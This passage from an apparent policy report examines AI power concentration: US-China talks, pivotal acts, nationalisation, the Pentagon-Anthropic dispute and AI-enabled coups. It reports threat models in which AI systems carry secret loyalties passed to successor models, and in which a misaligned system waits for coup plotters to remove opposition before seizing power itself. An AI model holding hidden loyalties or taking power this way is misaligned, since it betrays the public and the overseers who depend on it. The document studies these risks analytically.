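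The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them an AI dialogue, but the difference is mostly in vocabulary. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the name is not evidence that Washington wanted to negotiate about systems far beyond human ability. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

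Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to be involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

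None of these announcements limits what either country may build. An incident channel could stop a runaway system or a mysterious cyberattack from starting a war, and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted something like it. But it wouldn't let either government check whether the other is racing. The two leaders also want different things from diplomacy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules in the same week that Xi asked for cooperation on safety.

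The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the Shenzhen summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the dispute over them unresolved. Washington may see the restrictions as a way to keep a safe lead while the two sides talk, but Beijing could reasonably take them as evidence that the United States intends to race.

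## How countermeasures change the concentration of power

Supporters of chip controls, sabotage or a ban on superintelligence often say that these measures keep any one actor from dominating the rest. Critics say the measures create a dominant actor, because anyone who can stop every other project is strong enough to rule. Both can be right about the same measure. American chip controls, for example, make a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence less likely and an American one more likely.

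### Five projects

Suppose five projects hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the world's frontier AI capability. Economists measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the squares, which gives 2,250 here (900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100). Five equal projects would score 2,000 and a monopoly 10,000.

If the two largest projects merge, the index rises to 3,750. If a rival destroys the largest project instead, the index also rises, to about 2,755, because the other four projects hold everything that remains. The former second-largest project then leads with about 36 percent, a larger share than the destroyed project had.

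Milder sabotage can lower concentration. If it cuts the leader's capability from 30 to 20, the index falls to about 2,160. Sabotage raises concentration only if it leaves the leader with less than about 11. A saboteur who cared only about preventing dominance would therefore slow the leader only to its rivals' level. But few saboteurs could control the damage so precisely, and the most likely saboteur is a competitor that wants to lead.

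The index also depends on what one counts as a separate project. Suppose the three largest are American companies and the US government takes control of all three. Their capabilities have not changed, but one actor now holds 75 percent, and the index rises to 5,950. The index also leaves out how each project makes decisions. A project whose chief nobody can dismiss is more dangerous than an equally capable one that its directors, its employees and the courts can all stop. The index doesn't show how fast shares are changing either, which would matter a great deal during an intelligence recursion.

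### A leader that stops everyone else

A leading project could use its AI to shut down all its competitors. If it succeeded, it would probably become a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxes.

A singleton need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Any of them could solve problems that rival states struggle with, such as arms races. But nobody could correct a bad singleton. When a country ruins its economy today, its rivals overtake it, some of its citizens emigrate and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance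 it might last forever.

Bostrom also suggests that a singleton set up in advance might share the benefits more fairly than one that grew out of a single actor's technological lead. That gives actors who are behind a reason to negotiate while they still have something to offer.

The idea of using a temporary lead to secure a permanent political settlement is older than AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. He hoped the American monopoly on the bomb could bring about a world government.

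#### The argument for a pivotal act

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that a careful AI developer would have to do something equally drastic. Chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors will be able to build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the leader builds only a harmless system, or if the largest developers all hold back, somebody else will eventually build the dangerous one. He concludes that the first group with a powerful and obedient AI must carry out a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents everybody else from building an AI that kills everyone.

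Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop everyone else.

Whether such an act would be worth the risk depends on which disasters one counts. Suppose a leader has four rivals, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is about 19 percent. If using AI to stop them carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, stopping them looks safer. But suppose a leader who succeeds also has a one-in-four chance of becoming a permanent tyrant. The risk of catastrophe or tyranny is then about 33 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), and leaving the rivals alone is better unless one of them would seize power itself. The leader is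 unlikely to estimate the chance of tyranny well, because few people expect to become tyrants.

#### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that the world must not let unsafe projects continue, but denies that the first developer of AGI should therefore stop them by force. Critch argues that well before the developer has AGI, it will have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

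Critch's more original point is that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to disable its competitors has to hire people willing to do that, and they will be hard to manage. Competitors hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the company ever gets the technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but thinks AI developers should not hold that power.

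In the discussion of *Pivotal Act Intentions*, several people doubted that outsiders would help. One pointed out that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its danger is easier to understand than AI's and much less money depends on it. This commenter also thought a developer acting alone was far more likely to succeed than a group of governments, even allowing for the enemies it would make. Another replied that every government would treat the developer as an enemy and that countries would rebuild the chip factories. This second commenter argued that the developer would have to defeat their armies and then govern them, and that an AI able to do this safely would be about as hard to build as a fully trustworthy one.

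The reply about rebuilding is convincing because destroying chips once gains only the time it takes to replace them. A developer that wanted a permanent result would therefore need permanent control. The comparison with virus research is a fair warning about governments, but the commenter who made it later conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to restricting AI than expected.

In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many institutions bring about the change together. Several states and companies might each build part of an "AI immune system" that makes the internet much more secure and physically shuts down hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running this system would treat countries that refused monitoring, and who would control it.

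A longer reply to Critch distinguishes two meanings of "safe", causing no harm and preventing harm. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the resulting shortage did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious developer that always refuses to interfere with others might cause no disaster itself but fail to prevent one.

Yudkowsky's question about control applies to any arrangement that can shut down a project anywhere in the world, whether one company or twenty governments run it. The number of owners still matters, because if separate governments own the parts and must all agree before the system acts, a would-be dictator has to win over every one of them.

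### A government that takes control of its own companies

A government can also concentrate power by taking control of the AI developers on its territory, most completely by nationalising them. In 1946 Congress put American production of fissile material, the fuel for atomic bombs, under government ownership, and it did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. A president cannot easily nationalise an industry alone. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress.

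The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers and direct the use of scarce materials and facilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to make developers report large training runs. No court has decided whether the government could also use the act to force a developer to retrain a model without its safeguards.

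Katzke and Futerman warn that a national project would shift power within the country as well as between countries. Because a race rewards speed and secrecy, the public would have little say in how the people in charge used their power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists seven things that an American national project would have to do: keep its lead, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid losing control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If the project had an 80 percent chance of doing each of these, given success with the ones before, its chance of doing all seven would be about 21 percent.

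Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, as high for a national project and medium for an international halt, today's light regulation and mutual threats of sabotage. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher openly favour a halt. Their medium rating for a halt is therefore the most informative, because they had an incentive to rate its risk lower.

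#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can put pressure on a company without owning it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

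In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Dario Amodei said the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the government was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

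The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts ruled differently on each. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

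The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. A company that could veto military operations would have a worrying amount of power. But this argument only justifies buying AI from another company, not punishing a company for its criticism, which the California judge found the Pentagon had done.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. An AI built to refuse to take part in a coup could raise the same fear, and its developer might lose government business to one that does not add such refusals.

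#### The NSA's reported request

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies had raised fears that AI would soon threaten the encryption that protects the internet.

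*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the agency's effort as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings, but they announced no pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

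If the newspaper is right, the NSA had a good reason for its request, because criminals could do enormous damage with a method for breaking common encryption. But the agency reads foreign messages as well as protecting American ones, so it would benefit from learning of a weakness before anyone else could fix it. A private request also avoids review by the courts and debate in Congress. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that widespread cryptography might make a centrally controlled singleton harder to form. A state that alone could read everybody's messages would not face that obstacle.

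The episode also partly supports Critch. Alarming new capabilities apparently led a government to act, without any developer using force against its competitors. But the government made a confidential request to two companies, whereas Critch had in mind broad, open regulation.

### A small group that seizes the state

Coups usually need many helpers, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

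Suppose a coup needs 100 key people, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 5 percent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the plotters need only 10 people, and the chance rises to about 74 percent. In reality refusals spread, which makes a large conspiracy even more fragile than this calculation suggests.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

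- AI systems could replace soldiers and officials while openly obeying one leader, who would no longer need to persuade anyone.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that seem to serve the law. If those systems helped to train their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking, designing weapons and influencing the public, so that nobody else could see what was coming or resist it.

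The plotters could be heads of state, generals or the executives of an AI company. An executive has no army but could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the army later buys. A head of state already commands the armed forces and might need only AI that does not question orders.

Several countermeasures make an AI-assisted coup easier. A government that expects foreign spies restricts access to its best models, which leaves fewer insiders to raise the alarm. If it fears falling behind, it may rush AI into its armed forces before anyone has checked the systems for hidden loyalties. A national project gives one chain of command exclusive access to the strongest AI in the country.

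A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a human coup could turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it under control while it did so. A misaligned system could wait until the plotters had removed everyone able to resist, then take power for itself.

### One project or several

A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could pause when its researchers found a problem. Guards could also protect one set of model weights more easily than five. But the public would have no other project to compare its claims with, and anyone who seized control of it would control all of the country's most advanced AI. Separate projects can examine one another's models and offer a government an alternative supplier.

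A rough calculation shows how the number of AI projects might affect the overall risk. Suppose each project has the same independent risk of a catastrophic accident, and the risk of somebody using AI to seize power is inversely proportional to the number of projects, so that it is 20 percent with one project and 10 percent with two. The table gives the chance of an accident, a seizure of power or both.

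| Number of projects | Accident risk 1% each | Accident risk 5% each | Accident risk 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 24% | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 19% | 35% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% | 43% |
| 5 | 9% | 26% | 57% |

A single project is the best choice if accidents are very likely and the worst if they are rare. In between, two or three projects do better than one or five. Much of the disagreement over centralising AI development is therefore about whether the technology or its owners are the greater danger.

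The invented numbers probably make a large field of projects look better than it would be, because competition would make each project less careful. They also hold only if the projects' owners are independent of one another. If one president can command all five companies in a field, they offer little more protection against that president than a single company would.

An international project could divide control among states that do not trust each other, so that no single government could use the AI against the rest. Its main weakness would be that the host country could send in soldiers to seize the chips and the model. Members could reduce this danger by spreading the chips over several countries, with too few in any one of them to run the whole system. This would slow the work, and most of the hosts could still conspire to seize the system from the other members.

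### Who would oversee the enforcers

A treaty banning superintelligence could also concentrate power. A body able to enforce the ban against the United States or China would have to be stronger than either country, which would make it nearly a singleton. If the body were weaker, it could enforce the ban only against less powerful parties.

Nuclear inspections suggest that dividing the work among institutions can partly limit the concentration of power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look for violations, and the agency's board of 35 countries can report a violator to the UN Security Council. Because the agency has no troops, it cannot impose a world dictatorship, but it also could not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

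Enforcers need more power when the forbidden work is easier to hide. If better algorithms made computation 27 times as productive over three years, as in the earlier example, the 16-chip registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty would have to fall below a single chip to catch the same work. Inspectors would then have to monitor homes and offices for individual chips, which would intrude on ordinary people in a way that looking for data centres does not. Enforcement might therefore become more intrusive the longer a ban lasted, unless the treaty's restrictions on algorithm research worked.

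Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, before they decide whether to use it. This would give governments time to settle who may use the switch and who may overrule them. They could, for instance, let the enforcers disable hardware but forbid them to run any AI more capable than the models they police. The enforcers would depend on their members for any work that needed a more capable AI. However, a government facing an emergency might use a half-finished switch before anyone had agreed on the rules.

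### Safeguards against a seizure of power

#### Divided control

A developer or government could require several people to approve any dangerous use of its AI. Suppose any three of five keyholders can unlock the system, and each has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three join is less than 1 percent. If one president appoints all five for their loyalty, the chance may be close to the 10 percent for a single keyholder. Similarly, governments can buy military AI from several developers so that one hidden loyalty cannot spread through the entire force.

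#### Legal limits

Laws can forbid the use of AI against the constitution and require Congress to approve a government takeover. Courts enforce such limits well when they have time. The Truman case took less than two months, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took about seven months to reach the September ruling, and even then two courts had reached opposite results under different laws. If AI development sped up tenfold, seven months of litigation would span nearly six years of progress at the earlier pace. At that speed, rules that stop a project until a judge or legislature approves it would work better than rules that let it continue until somebody wins a lawsuit.

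#### Transparency

Outsiders can resist a capability only if they know about it, so developers could tell legislators and independent auditors what their unreleased models can do, publish the rules those models follow and protect employees who report a secret loyalty. The NSA's reported request is an example of the opposite approach. Some secrets do deserve protection. For example, publishing a method for breaking encryption is dangerous before anyone has a fix. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the method secret but tell a wide range of legislators and judges that it exists and who has it.

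#### AI that refuses

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need principles that outrank its operators' instructions, just as people may want soldiers to disobey illegal orders. AI systems that reliably refused to take part in a coup would restore some of the protection that human helpers now provide.

It is hard to say exactly what such a system should refuse. An AI that followed the law might help a president who had first changed the law or packed the courts. An AI that judged for itself whether a government was legitimate would hold unelected political power, and its judgment could be wrong. Whoever holds the weights could also train these refusals away, as with refusals to help trample other countries.

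This suggests setting modest limits and backing them with other safeguards. Developers could train models to refuse clearly illegitimate requests, such as helping to cancel an election or hiding a loyalty in another model, and to leave disputed cases to people. Auditors could test for these refusals before a government buys the model. After the September ruling, American developers have reason to seek a law that explicitly allows such limits in military AI, so that the Pentagon cannot treat them as sabotage.

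### The countermeasures compared

These are rough judgements about what each measure would do if nothing else changed.

| Countermeasure | Effect on concentration | Who might gain too much power | How reversible the effect is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the leader | Lowers it between states, but may raise it at home | Whoever runs the state's own project | Partly: the project can stop, but the knowledge remains |
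| Copying the leader's model | Lowers it | Few actors, though some copies may reach reckless users | Hardly: nobody can be sure of recovering every copy |
| Denying chips to laggards | Raises it | The leader and its chip suppliers | Easily at first, less so once the laggards have fallen far behind |
| Hardening | Reduces the power that a lead brings | Few actors, unless the defences also shield a secret project | Easily |
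| Aligning with the leader | Raises it | The leader | Less and less as dependence grows |
| Merging with or buying a rival | Raises it | The combined firm | Slowly: a court can order a break-up |
| Verified ban | Keeps any project from pulling ahead, but gives enforcers new power | The enforcers | Easily while members can leave, hardly if the enforcers outgrow them |
| Limited sabotage of the leader | Lowers it if the leader falls only to its rivals' level | The runner-up | Partly: the leader can rebuild, but distrust lasts |
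| Destroying the leader | Usually raises it | The strongest surviving project | Hardly: the victim may rebuild, but it cannot undo a war |
| Government takeover of domestic firms | Raises it sharply | The government, or a faction within it | Partly: legislators can return the firms, unless a coup comes first |
| Pivotal act | Raises it to the maximum | The leader, or its AI | Probably not at all |
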